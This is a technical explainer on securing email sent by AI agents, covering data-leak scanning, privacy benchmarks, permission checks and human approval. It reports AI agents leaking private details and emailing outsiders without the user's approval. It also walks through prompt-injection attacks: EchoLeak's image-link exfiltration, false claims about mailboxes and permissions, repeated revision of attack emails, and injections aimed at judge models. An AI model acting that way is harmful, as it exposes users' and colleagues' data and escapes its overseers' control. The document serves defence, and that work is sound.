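The checksum was designed to catch typing errors, and one in ten random 16-digit strings passes it, because whatever the first 15 digits are, exactly one of the ten possible final digits makes the total a multiple of 10. If a company's outgoing mail contains 2,000 random 16-digit order numbers a day, about 200 will look like valid card numbers. The scanner can eliminate many of these by checking whether the first digits belong to a card issuer and whether words such as "expires" appear nearby.

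Passwords and access keys have no common checksum. Some services start every key with the same few characters, which a pattern can match. For other keys, a scanner can measure how random a string looks by calculating its entropy per character,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the string that consists of character i. A string of 16 different characters scores 4 bits, and one character repeated 16 times scores 0. Tracking codes also score high, while a password such as "Summer2026" looks much like ordinary text.

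If the organisation knows which values it must protect, such as customer numbers or salaries, the scanner can search for them directly. It can store them as keyed hashes, which are fingerprints that nobody can compute without a secret key, and compare these with fingerprints of values in the outgoing text. If the hashes had no key, anyone who obtained them could recover a short number by trying every possibility. Requiring two values from the same record, such as a surname and a date of birth, avoids false alarms from common surnames. The scanner can also catch passages copied from a confidential document by comparing fingerprints of overlapping runs of words.

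All these methods look for particular characters, so they miss a secret that the agent puts in other words. Suppose a personnel record gives a salary of £62,400. A draft that says "she earns a little over sixty-two thousand" matches neither the pattern nor the record, and "about twice what you're on" reveals the salary to a reader who knows their own pay. Such leaks are a particular problem with agents because they routinely summarise and reword text. Cai and colleagues therefore count close paraphrases and strong implications as leaks, as well as exact copies.

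A trained text classifier can detect that a passage concerns health or pay even when the wording is new, but it typically returns only a topic, which doesn't determine whether this recipient may have the information. An LLM judge can assess both the topic and the recipient, but it needs the same protection as a judge for incoming mail, because a quoted thread may contain a prompt injection aimed at it.

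### Why the recipient changes the answer

Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which *IDP-Bench* (2026) dates to 2004, a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of its setting. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five features of a flow that must all fit those norms: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes from sender to recipient.

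For example, suppose that Tom has told his employer about an operation so that it can arrange his sick leave.

| Recipient | What the agent may properly send |
|---|---|
| The personnel department | The dates of his absence and his medical certificate |
| The colleague covering his work | The dates only |
| A customer | The name of another contact |

As with payroll data, a suitable rule has to depend on both the recipient and the type of information, and often on the reason for sharing it.

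### Testing agents and judges on the distinction

Agents often fail to separate what a recipient needs to know from what the recipient shouldn't see. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 125 simulated office tasks, each normally involving four facts that the recipient needed and four that the recipient shouldn't get. DeepSeek-R1 revealed a forbidden fact in 15.8% of tasks, the lowest share, but passed on only 53.1% of the necessary facts. Grok-3 passed on 95.0% of the necessary facts but revealed a forbidden one in 50.9% of tasks. Across the models, messages that included more of the necessary facts tended to leak more.

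Models generally leaked less to outsiders than within the company. GPT-5, for example, revealed a forbidden fact in 16.7% of its messages to outsiders and 41.7% of its messages to colleagues at the same level. A scanner that checked only mail leaving the company would miss the leaks between colleagues. A language model judged which facts each message revealed, and its judgements matched human labels 83% to 91% of the time.

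More recent models have the same problem. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and framework on 936 tasks in applications such as Gmail, Slack and Google Docs. None of the tasks included a request for protected information, and the agents could complete them without revealing any. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and framework | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
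|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to encourage leaks, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. Their rates therefore don't measure how often agents leak in everyday use. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which describes a similar benchmark, warns against treating its leakage rates as estimates of real-world harm. It adds that judgments about what is appropriate can vary between cultures and organisations, so a builder should check the rules with the people whose information the agent handles.

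The average leakage rate across the 12 agents was 17.1% for credit-card details and 29.4% for US social security numbers, against 76.5% for booking details and 84.7% for personal preferences. The agents were better at protecting the kinds of information that pattern matching can also catch. A scanner that searches only for card and identity numbers would miss the booking details and preferences that the agents leaked more often.

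Asking a model directly whether a disclosure is proper can work better than relying on the agent to withhold private information. *IDP-Bench* notes that, in an earlier study, models often behaved differently when carrying out a task than when answering questions about it. *Privacy in Action* (2025) tested PrivacyChecker, which prompts the agent to list the information flows in its task and judge each one. With GPT-4o, the leakage rate fell from 33.1% to 8.3%. Some of the remaining leaks occurred because the model's action did not match its judgment, which is a good reason to have code outside the model enforce that judgment.

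Cai and colleagues built such enforcement for email and tested it on 149 tasks. In their baseline, a separate checker examined each draft and sent any that failed back to the agent for repair. They compared this with a version in which a small local model first rewrites the draft under a "contract" that specifies which content to keep and which to make more general, and forbids invented facts. The table gives the share of tasks in which the final email leaked private information. The probing requests pushed for exact values, original records or other private details.

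| Method | Ordinary requests | Probing requests |
|---|---|---|
| Checker, with repairs by the agent | 11.4% | 28.2% |
| Local rewriting only | 5.4% | 21.5% |
| Local rewriting, then the checker | 4.0% | 18.8% |

With ordinary requests, rewriting and checking together also raised the share of usable emails from 85.2% to 92.6%, so the method didn't succeed by deleting everything. The contract helped reduce leaks. When the same drafts from probing requests were rewritten under a general instruction to protect privacy, 32.2% leaked, compared with 14.8% when they were rewritten under the contract.

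The results give less support to the checker. When requests probed for details, it approved almost every rewritten draft at the first attempt, yet 28 of the 149 emails still leaked sensitive information. Cai and colleagues used the same underlying model, with different prompts, to check drafts and to measure leaks. When measuring leaks, the model had the benchmark's list of sensitive items, which the checker presumably didn't have. They didn't conduct a formal human evaluation. An LLM checker is worth adding, but someone who keeps asking for details may still get them.

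Keeping information from the agent that writes the email also reduces the risk. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes AirGapAgent, in which one model selects the personal data a task needs, and a second model, which deals with outsiders, receives only that data.

### Does the message follow from the request?

A message can have an approved recipient and harmless content and still be something the user never wanted sent. Progent checks for this using written permissions, while AlignmentCheck uses a language model.

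*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) expresses permissions as rules about tools and their arguments. A rule might allow the email-sending tool only when the recipient is a particular address.

1. Before the agent reads any mail, a language model turns the user's request into a set of rules, called a policy.
2. Ordinary code checks each tool call against the policy. It applies the rules that forbid calls first, and blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent normally receives an error message and can continue with the task.
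3. After a call, a language model may propose a new policy that takes account of the result.
4. A solver, which is a program that can prove statements in logic, compares the two policies. A change that adds no permissions takes effect automatically, and any other change needs approval.

In symbols, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

where A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows. Replacing one permitted recipient with another therefore needs approval, because the new policy allows a call that the old one didn't.

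In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to do what Alice's email says. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to post a summary of recent mail on Slack, so the agent needs permission to read the mail and post a message, and somebody has to approve both. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the policy narrows automatically to that one recipient. One of the recent emails tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this misleads the model that updates the policy, the model may propose permission to send email, but the solver will detect that this expands the policy, and the approver can refuse.

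*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that Progent still depends on a language model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver resolves part of the second objection, because a deceived model can't add a permission without approval. But a careless approver can still grant it, and the first policy may already be too broad. Progent also doesn't cover attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. For example, if a rule allows the agent to send Alice any text, an attacker could use the agent to send her someone else's salary.

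AlignmentCheck interprets an agent's actions instead of matching them against rules. It is part of LlamaFirewall, a set of open-source checks for AI agents that Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) developed at Meta. After each action, a separate language model receives the user's request, the agent's earlier steps, and the latest action with the agent's stated reasoning. The model describes the action, reasons about whether the action serves the request, and returns true or false. In one example from its prompt, the user wants a summary of renewable energy news and the agent opens the user's private notes, which counts as misaligned. To check email this way, the agent's framework would have to wait for the answer before sending each message.

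AlignmentCheck's prompt tells the model to flag only actions that are clearly unrelated to the request and to accept doubtful ones. This should reduce false alarms, but a reply to the right customer is clearly related to a request to answer that customer, so it will probably pass even if it contains a colleague's medical details. AlignmentCheck can catch a message the user never asked for, but it doesn't replace a content check.

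Chennabasappa and colleagues also don't show the checking model the raw results of tool calls, so that an injection in an email can't reach it directly. The agent may still repeat the attacker's words in its reasoning, so they recommend scanning that reasoning with a text classifier before the checking model reads it. Withholding the results also leaves the checking model with less evidence. If the user says "do what Alice's email asks", the model can't see the email and has to rely on the agent's account of it. In a published example, two checks took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds. Smaller models would be cheaper, but they judged less accurately.

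### How much the agent is sending

The number of messages an agent sends may be clearly wrong even when each one passes its own checks. Nylas suggests limiting each account, for example to 50 messages an hour. This stops a faulty loop or a spam run early, but it doesn't stop exfiltration, since one email can carry a whole customer list. The limit should also cover the number of recipients and the size of attachments. The framework should keep the count, so the agent can't reset it by starting a new session.

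Geene recommends looking for sessions in which the agent reads more than 20 emails and then tries to send something outside the organisation. An agent that summarises a day's mail could easily read that many, so a builder should base the number on how many emails the agent normally reads.

Near-identical emails to many recipients may be spam or phishing, but they may also be newsletters or notices to customers. Comparing them with the user's request will often show whether they are legitimate. Text that the agent has copied from an incoming email to send to several people is more suspicious, because a prompt injection can spread between agents only if they reproduce it.

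Someone who keeps asking an agent for the same information gets several chances to obtain it. In Guo and colleagues' tests, running each task five times instead of once raised the share of tasks with at least one leak by 4 to 19 percentage points. The software should therefore count refused disclosures for each correspondent and pass the conversation to a person after a few.

### Attachments, links, rules and drafts

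The wrapper has to fetch any attachment and extract its text, including comments, tracked changes and hidden spreadsheet columns, before running the content checks. If it can't read the file, it should hold the message for approval.

A link to a shared document may give the recipient access to the whole document, so the wrapper should check the document and its sharing settings as though the agent had attached it. A web address can also contain data, often after a question mark, and the wrapper should decode this data and scan it with the rest of the message. If the address is for a picture, it can leak data as soon as a program loads the picture, even if nobody clicks on it.

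Once an agent creates a forwarding rule, the mail service forwards every matching email without another tool call, so a check on the sending tool will miss both the rule and the forwarded mail. The framework should treat a new forwarding rule as permission to send all future mail to the forwarding address, and most agents shouldn't have a tool for creating these rules. Calendar invitations need checking as well, because creating one can email its title and notes to everyone invited.

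The software should scan a draft when the agent saves it, so the user gets a warning before the email goes out. It should scan the email again just before sending, because the text may have changed.

### Asking a person to approve

A person reviewing a message can recognise that it is inappropriate for reasons that no rule covers, but the approval has to come from outside the agent. Proton Bridge MCP does not send mail until the assistant sets a flag, which it is supposed to do only after showing the user the recipient, subject and text. Considus calls this "a speed bump and not a wall", because an assistant under an attacker's influence could set the flag without showing the message to the user. The program also has a setting that lets the assistant write drafts but gives it no tools for sending.

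Geene likewise recommends that the agent write drafts and a person run the command that sends them. But the guide's batch script sends every draft in the folder and keeps no record of which ones the person reviewed. A draft the agent saved after the review would go out with the others. The software should record approval of one exact version of a draft, including its recipients and attachments, and require new approval if anything changes.

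Shi and colleagues' tests give some evidence on how many approvals a system would request, but little on whether people would still read the requests after dozens in one afternoon. In AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, only 6% of policy updates needed approval. The researchers then tested both automatic acceptance of every request and careful human review of every policy. Most attacks failed even with automatic acceptance, because the policies still blocked them.

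The other published figures are estimates. Nylas thinks 5% to 10% of an agent's actions are risky enough to need a person. Geene says human review works poorly above 200 messages a day, and it allows less than ten seconds to write, review and send each message. At ten seconds each, 200 messages would take 33 minutes, but ten seconds is hardly enough to read a long reply and its attachments.

Asking a person to approve fewer messages can make their review more careful. Suppose one outgoing message in 1,000 is harmful. Someone who has to review every message will see 999 harmless ones for each harmful one, and will have little reason to expect the next one to be harmful. If automatic checks select 50 of the 1,000 for review and the harmful one is among them, the reviewer has far less to read and more reason to read it carefully, because one message in 50 is now harmful. The benefit depends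 on the checks' recall, since the reviewer never sees a harmful message that the checks miss. A builder can measure reviewers' attention by occasionally adding a test draft with a known mistake and counting how many of these drafts they catch. The system never sends the test drafts, even if a reviewer approves them.

### One reply through every check

Suppose Dana, a customer, asks when her order will arrive and why it is late. The user tells the agent to answer her, and it writes this draft: "Your order will arrive on Thursday. The tracking number is 7302 1185 4406 2912. I'm sorry for the delay, but Tom has been away since his operation." The agent can tell Dana the delivery date, but it shouldn't tell her about Tom's operation.

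| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Recipient | Passes. Dana wrote the email that the agent is answering, the company has written to her before, and the draft has no other recipients. |
| Card numbers and secrets | Passes. The tracking number has a valid Luhn total of 60, but it begins with 7, which no major card network uses. |
| Known records | Passes. Tom's record says "knee surgery", and the draft shares only his first name with it. |
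| Text classifier | Uncertain. "Operation" may refer to health or to business. |
| LLM judge | Fails. The date concerns Dana's own order, but Tom disclosed his operation only to arrange his leave. |
| Purpose | Passes. The user asked for a reply to Dana, and the draft answers her questions. |
| Volume | Passes. The agent is sending one message, and its text isn't a copy of another. |
| Attachments and links | Passes. There are none. |

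Only the judge finds the problem, so one clear failure should stop the draft, without averaging the results. But blocking the reply altogether would leave Dana without her delivery date, and asking the user to approve it would work only if they noticed a friendly remark about a colleague.

The wrapper can instead have the draft rewritten, with instructions to keep the date, the tracking number and the apology, make the reason more general, and add no new facts. "A member of staff has been ill" isn't general enough, because Dana deals only with Tom and would know who it was. "I'm sorry for the delay, which was at our end" answers her without revealing anything about him. Inventing a problem at the warehouse would also protect Tom, but it would mean lying to the customer.

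The new draft goes through all the checks again, and the wrapper sends that exact version if it passes. The message doesn't need approval because Dana is a known recipient and there is no attachment. If the judge still flags the reply after three rewrites, the limit Cai and colleagues used, the wrapper holds it and shows the user the flagged sentence.

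## Attacks that scanning misses

In Dana's order, every check could read the draft, and the LLM judge detected that it revealed too much. In other cases, a scanner may be unable to read the message, the message may look like ordinary mail, or the right verdict may depend on a fact that isn't in the text. Attackers can also send more than one message, and revise the next one when the last one fails.

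### Limits inherited from older filters

Spam filters and data loss prevention (DLP) systems had some of these problems long before AI agents used email. The simplest is content they can't read. Without the password, a scanner gets little more than the name, type and size of an encrypted file, incoming or outgoing, so it can't determine whether the file is dangerous. The organisation has to either block every such file, including the payslips and medical letters that honest senders encrypt for good reasons, or let some through unexamined.

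A spammer can also lower a statistical filter's score by adding words typical of legitimate mail, a weakness that Lowd and Meek studied in 2005. For example, if the sum in the word-counting classifier's formula is 2 and the added words contribute −4, the score falls from 0.88 to 0.12, although the original message remains in full. The danger varies between detectors, and padding with whole harmless emails barely affected the one that Hashmi and colleagues tested in 2026.

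Filters also lack context, because most check one message at a time. A customer list can leave in twenty short replies that each contain one name, and a request may make sense only when read with an email from last month. In older systems, a human reader could fill some of these gaps. An employee who gets an odd request may remember that the project ended last year, or ask a colleague. An agent has only the text in its context and whatever its tools return, so it may lack the same facts that the scanner lacks.

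### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let a hostile email that read like normal business pass several controls in turn. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack, largely from Aim Labs' account. An outsider sent an email to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot about internal work, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's own material. The email led Copilot to put confidential details into the web address of a picture in its answer. The employee's chat window then tried to load the picture without the employee clicking on anything, sending the details to the attacker's server.

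| Control | What it assumed | Why the assumption failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | An injection reads differently from business mail | The email read like a request to the employee |
| Access permissions | Copilot could safely combine anything the employee was allowed to read | One item came from an outsider and influenced what Copilot did with the rest |
| Link filter on the answer | Outside links would be in the format that the filter removed | The filter missed another valid way of writing a link |
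| List of domains that could supply pictures | An approved domain wouldn't pass data to anyone else | A Microsoft service on an approved domain would fetch outside addresses on request |
| The user's own judgement | The user would notice a suspicious answer | The answer didn't mention the email, and the leak looked like a broken picture |

The classifier was the only check for an injection in the incoming email. The data left when the chat window displayed an answer. Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so a DLP scanner had no outgoing message to examine. The checks on recipients, content and approval in the previous section would not have run either, because they depend on a tool call that sends something.

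A builder therefore has to check displayed answers as well as mail. A chat window that loads no external images would have prevented the automatic leak whatever the email said, though a user could still have clicked on a link. Reddy and Gujral also recommend separating outside text from internal documents in the model's input and basing access on each item's source. Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as a case of the "lethal trifecta", in which a system combines private data, malicious text and a way to send data out. An email agent can hardly avoid the first two, so the builder has to control the third.

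Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. The repair took about five months. The Decoder reports that Microsoft released a first fix in April 2025 but that new problems appeared in May. Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May and the public advisory to 11 June. A Microsoft spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Aim's report had let the company deal with the problem "before our customers were impacted". According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said in its disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild.

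Cybersecurity Dive reports a similar view from Gruss of Aim Security, who saw no evidence that anyone had targeted customers but said Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk. Outsiders can't easily confirm that there were no victims, since the attack was designed so that users wouldn't notice it. Microsoft presumably has server records that would show more.

The same kind of leak has occurred before and after EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that Microsoft learned of in February 2024 and fixed that July. An email made Copilot collect private information from the inbox and hide it in a link, but the user had to click the link, a step EchoLeak did not require. A later Microsoft advisory, *CVE 2026 42824*, describes another Copilot flaw, which Microsoft had already fixed, that could disclose information to an unauthorised attacker. Ravia (2025), in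 *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, warned on Aim's behalf that EchoLeak's technique might also work on other assistants.

### False claims about the mailbox

EchoLeak's email still contained a request. Wu and colleagues designed an attack on email agents that instead makes false claims about the state of the mailbox, so that the action the attacker wants seems necessary. Two reviewers read the agents' reasoning in all 353 successful trials and found that the agent had accepted the claim as true each time. When the researchers left the false claim out of the emails, the success rate fell from 73.54% to about 23%.

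Wu and colleagues gave 120 of these messages to four widely downloaded spam and phishing classifiers, and each flagged only 5% to 9% of them. They then tried defences designed for AI agents, again with 480 trials for each.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 353 | 73.54% |
| Four general methods, including warnings, delimiters and spotlighting | 342 to 350 | 71.25% to 72.92% |
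| Three LLM detectors | 334 to 341 | 69.58% to 71.04% |
| An instruction not to act on unverified claims about the mailbox | 291 | 60.63% |
| AlignmentCheck | 180 | 37.50% |
| Progent | 128 | 26.67% |
| EmailStateGuard, which checks the claim with the mail provider | 0 | 0% |

One of the three LLM detectors looked for emails that used unverified claims about the mailbox to justify a risky action. When it found one, the software put a warning in front of the email and let the agent read both, rather than blocking the email. Wu and colleagues don't report how many attacks this detector flagged, so it may have flagged many that the agent then obeyed. Its 69.58% result is therefore better evidence against relying on warnings than against detection.

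AlignmentCheck and Progent did better because they examine what the agent is about to do. However, an action can be within the agent's permissions and seem relevant to the user's task even though the reason for it is false. EmailStateGuard, the researchers' own defence, checks the reason by querying the mail provider over an authenticated connection. It checks, for example, whether the mailbox is full or a delivery failed, and blocks the action if the records contradict the email. If the claim is true, it also checks whether the tool, the recipient and the scope of the action fit the user's request, since a full mailbox doesn't justify sending its contents to a stranger.

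No attack succeeded in 480 trials, which is impressive, but Wu and colleagues tested their own guard against the attack they had built it to stop. They report no attempt to adapt the attack to the guard. An attacker who knew about it might base a false claim on something the provider has no record of, such as company policy. They also don't report how the guard treats harmless mail, so its effect on ordinary work is unknown. They calculate that the attack's true success rate could be as high as 0.79% (at 95% confidence). They acknowledge that this calculation treats the trials as independent, although each of the 120 emails appeared in four of them.

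The problem extends beyond email. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) attacked web and coding agents with false data instead of instructions. They could make web agents click on things the attacker chose and coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex run the attacker's code. A scanner that looks only for instructions would miss such an attack.

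### False claims about permission

A mail provider can confirm some claims in an email, such as that a mailbox is full, but not others, such as that a department head approved a refund. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) examines claims that a provider can't confirm. The researchers had a language model write 4,200 pairs of business emails, each pair differing in only one clause. In one email, the clause claimed that the user's assistant already had authority to act. In the other, the clause was neutral, saying for example that an automatic reply would be fine.

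Meta's Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, both text classifiers, barely distinguished the versions, with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. The test was bound to be hard because the text would be exactly the same if the claim of authority were true and therefore harmless. The classifiers were also given the email without the user's request. An LLM judge with the request could at least have detected that the user had asked only for a summary, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian didn't test one on these pairs.

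Ignoring all such claims isn't a good solution either, because some are genuine. If an employee asks an agent to file a travel refund once the department head approves it, the approval may well arrive by email. A design such as CaMeL, which prevents email text from adding steps to a task, could leave the agent unable to act on that approval.

An agent can also exceed its authority when nobody has lied to it. In another test, a colleague's email asked the agent to do an internal task that the user had authorised and to send an outsider a message that the user hadn't approved. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. A scanner for incoming attacks would have correctly let these emails through. When the user's instructions said that external messages needed approval, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the others' to zero. Builders can easily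 add that instruction, and a recipient check outside the model can enforce it.

Agents also made more of these mistakes when they were new to a job. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian authorized three models to act in loosely worded terms, then sent them a request that went beyond that authority. With no earlier exchanges, the models carried out 30% to 36% of such requests. After they had seen up to ten legitimate requests from the same sender, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 about 24%. But an attacker who takes part in those early exchanges could shape what the agent later treats as normal.

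### How well models resist by themselves

When a scanner misses an attack, the agent's model may still refuse it. The table gives attack success rates from both studies. Wu and colleagues made 80 single attempts on each model. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had Claude Sonnet 4.6 revise emails until an agent running on the same model sent an unauthorized message. They then sent the best of those emails, unchanged, to agents running on three other models.

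| Model | False claims about the mailbox | False claims about permission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.5% | 96.7%, after revision |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Not tested | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.0% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not tested | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.0% | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5 | 78.8% | Not tested |
| GLM-4.6 | 82.5% | Not tested |

The columns aren't directly comparable. In the permission study, any unauthorised email counted as a success, even a polite confirmation, while an attack in Wu and colleagues' study succeeded only if it stole a bill, sent a phishing link or did similar harm. The permission study's system prompt also told the agent to send mail without asking the user when it judged this appropriate. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since announced newer models, so these rates may not apply to an agent built today.

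Companies often publish figures for resistance to injection in a model's system card, the document that describes its capabilities and risks. Such a figure means little without a description of the attacks. Before any revision, the emails claiming permission succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 0.67% of the 150 scenarios. A test that stopped there would have made the model look almost immune. A published rate is easier to interpret if the system card states whether the attacks involved email, how many attempts each attacker had, and whether attackers could revise their messages after a failure.

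Some attacks fail even though the model doesn't resist them. Wu and colleagues examined their 127 failed attacks and found that the model had doubted or ignored the false claim in 27, rejected the supposed remedy in 21 and refused outright in 16. These 64 cases are about half of the failures. In another 12, the software required confirmation or further authorisation. The other 51 failed for reasons such as the agent completing only part of the attack, the agent using the wrong tool or the software failing. An agent with better tools might therefore be easier to exploit, even if its judgement were the same.

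Training a model to resist injection can also have unwanted effects. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, the version that Meta trained for this purpose. When the user had authorised only reading, Llama replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority, and SecAlign replied to 88.2%. The two models also read 4,300 attacks from LLMail-Inject, with instructions to summarise the mail and report anything suspicious. Neither sent any email, but Llama reported 89.8% of the attacks and SecAlign only 54.6%. SecAlign may have learned to ignore suspicious text, often even when told to report it. A user who gets no warning can't block the sender or alert colleagues.

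### Repeated attempts

The best detector in the first phase of LLMail-Inject missed 0.6% of attacks. If each attempt had an independent 0.6% chance of getting past it, the chance of at least one miss in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.006)ⁿ

If a scanner misses each attack with a probability of 0.6%, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰, or about 45%. The chance reaches 90% after 383 attempts. An attack that the scanner misses can still fail, because the agent may ignore the message.

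The assumption of independence is only illustrative, and real attempts can depart from it in either direction. If an attacker sends the same email 100 times to a scanner that always gives the same answer, the last 99 copies don't improve the attacker's chances. The 0.6% is also an average over many attackers. In an extreme case, 0.6% of attackers might know a method that always works while everyone else's always fails. The average would still be 0.6%, and so would a random attacker's chance of getting at least one email past the scanner in 100 attempts. Blocking a sender after several flagged messages also reduces the number of attempts, though attackers can change addresses.

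Attackers who learn from their failures succeed more often than they would if their attempts were independent. In the permission study, the attacking model had up to 45 attempts per scenario, in three series of 15. If each email independently had a 0.67% chance of success, 45 attempts would succeed in about 26% of scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in 96.7%. Persistence explains only part of the difference, since the attacker's first email succeeded in 61.4% of cases. The attacking model had the agent's system prompt and a list of persuasive techniques, so it started with a better attack than the fixed emails. A stranger would usually have less information, and wouldn't get the detailed feedback that an LLM judge gave after each attempt.

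Wu and colleagues repeatedly attacked 63 real email applications, each with six different models, using test mailboxes and invented private data. All 378 combinations eventually disclosed the data. The first success took 1.84 attempts on average, with model averages ranging from 1.41 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 2.40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second set of tests with one model and ten mail services, the average was 1.89.

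These applications were somewhat harder to attack than the laboratory agents. Data theft succeeded in 76.7% of the laboratory trials, and at that rate an attacker making independent attempts would need 1.3 tries on average. A defence that adds just another attempt or two offers little protection. Of the 63 applications, 57 could act without asking the user to confirm. Wu and colleagues reported the flaws to 67 vendors, and 22 acknowledged them, but the flaws were still unfixed when the paper came out.

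A builder should therefore count attempted attacks as well as the ones the scanner misses. Several flagged messages with similar content are evidence of an attack in progress, even if they come from different addresses. The framework can respond by lowering the scanner's threshold for similar mail or temporarily removing the agent's ability to send email. It also shouldn't send automatic replies that reveal the scanner's verdict, because an attacker can use them to improve the next attempt.

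### Attacks designed for a particular defence

A defender has to deploy a scanner before anyone can attack it, so attackers can design their messages around it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues got past twelve published defences by adapting their attacks to each. Adapting an attack takes skill, time and some way of learning whether it worked, so some attackers may not be able to do the same.

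An LLM judge also can't reliably separate instructions from data any more than an agent can, so an attacker can put an injection in the email to try to change its verdict. The injections that Scholten and Filar found in real phishing mail were meant to do this. Terekhov and colleagues, cited by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, used adaptive attacks to subvert models that monitor other models.

Several precautions reduce the risk. The judge should have no tools, so that a successful injection can change only its verdict. Ordinary code should accept only an expected label or score from the judge and treat any other output as a failed scan. Using different models for the judge and the agent may help, because one email then has to deceive both. But the emails that beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 also worked on three other models at least 63% of the time, so a second model may fail too.

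AlignmentCheck hides the email from the judge. This avoids direct injection but leaves the judge dependent on the agent's account. If a false claim has already convinced the agent, the agent may present the claim as fact in its reasoning. Wu and colleagues found this kind of reasoning in their successful attacks, which may partly explain why 37.5% of attacks still succeeded with AlignmentCheck in place.

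### Whether an agent can avoid every attack

Drawing on Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate actions. An attacker can falsely claim something that would make the action proper if it were true, such as that the user has consented. A defender who rejects all such claims will also reject the true ones.

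The formal version compares a situation in which the department head really has approved the refund with one in which an attacker has made up the approval. If everything the agent can observe is the same in both, including its memory and the results of any checks, it must act with the same probability, p, in each.

- In the attack, the agent wrongly acts with probability p.
- In the honest case, it wrongly refuses with probability 1 − p.

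The two probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. An agent that always makes the same choice from the same evidence will be wrong every time in one of the two situations. A better model or detector can't change this, because the evidence is the same in both situations.

The proof is sound, but it assumes that the two situations look identical. If the agent can look up the approval in the company's expenses system, the situations differ and the proof no longer applies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they haven't shown that such a pair exists in every deployment. The theorem also doesn't establish that indistinguishable cases will become more common as agents act more independently, but they reasonably expect this because attackers can invent any number of claims and each way of checking covers only some of them.

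Some attacks don't need a false statement. The researchers told the attacking model to use only arguments about the user's interests, such as the harm that a delay might cause, and not to invent earlier agreements. This rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the success rate on GPT-5.2 reached 79.0%. That figure is uncertain because the attacker sometimes broke these rules and claimed consent. If the argument about delay is true, checking the facts won't expose the attack. The agent has to decide whether a good reason to act also gives it permission, and a firm rule that only the user can grant permission would settle many of these cases.

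The usual reply to an impossibility argument is that security doesn't require perfection. The theorem shows that an error must sometimes occur, but not how hard it is for an attacker to cause one. With several layers of defense, an attacker may have to pass the incoming scanner, persuade the agent, satisfy a check against trusted records and stay within the permissions for the task before someone notices the failed attempts. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept much of this. They write that their argument "does not mean defenses are futile", and they recommend combining a model's judgement with a separate system that verifies claims.

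Layered checks add less protection when they miss the same attacks. Two checks that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their failures were independent, but 10% if they missed the same ones. In LLMail-Inject, adding three other detectors to the judge raised recall only from 0.994 to 0.998. A second text scanner is therefore often less useful than a check that uses different evidence, such as the mail provider's records or a phone call to the supplier.

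The two errors in the theorem may also differ in how much harm they do. If the agent can't verify a request to confirm a meeting, it might reasonably send the confirmation, because a mistaken one does little harm. If it can't verify a request to pay £20,000, it should wait for a person, even though most such requests are genuine. The agent can get the missing evidence by asking the user, if the user knows the answer and doesn't just rely on the same email.
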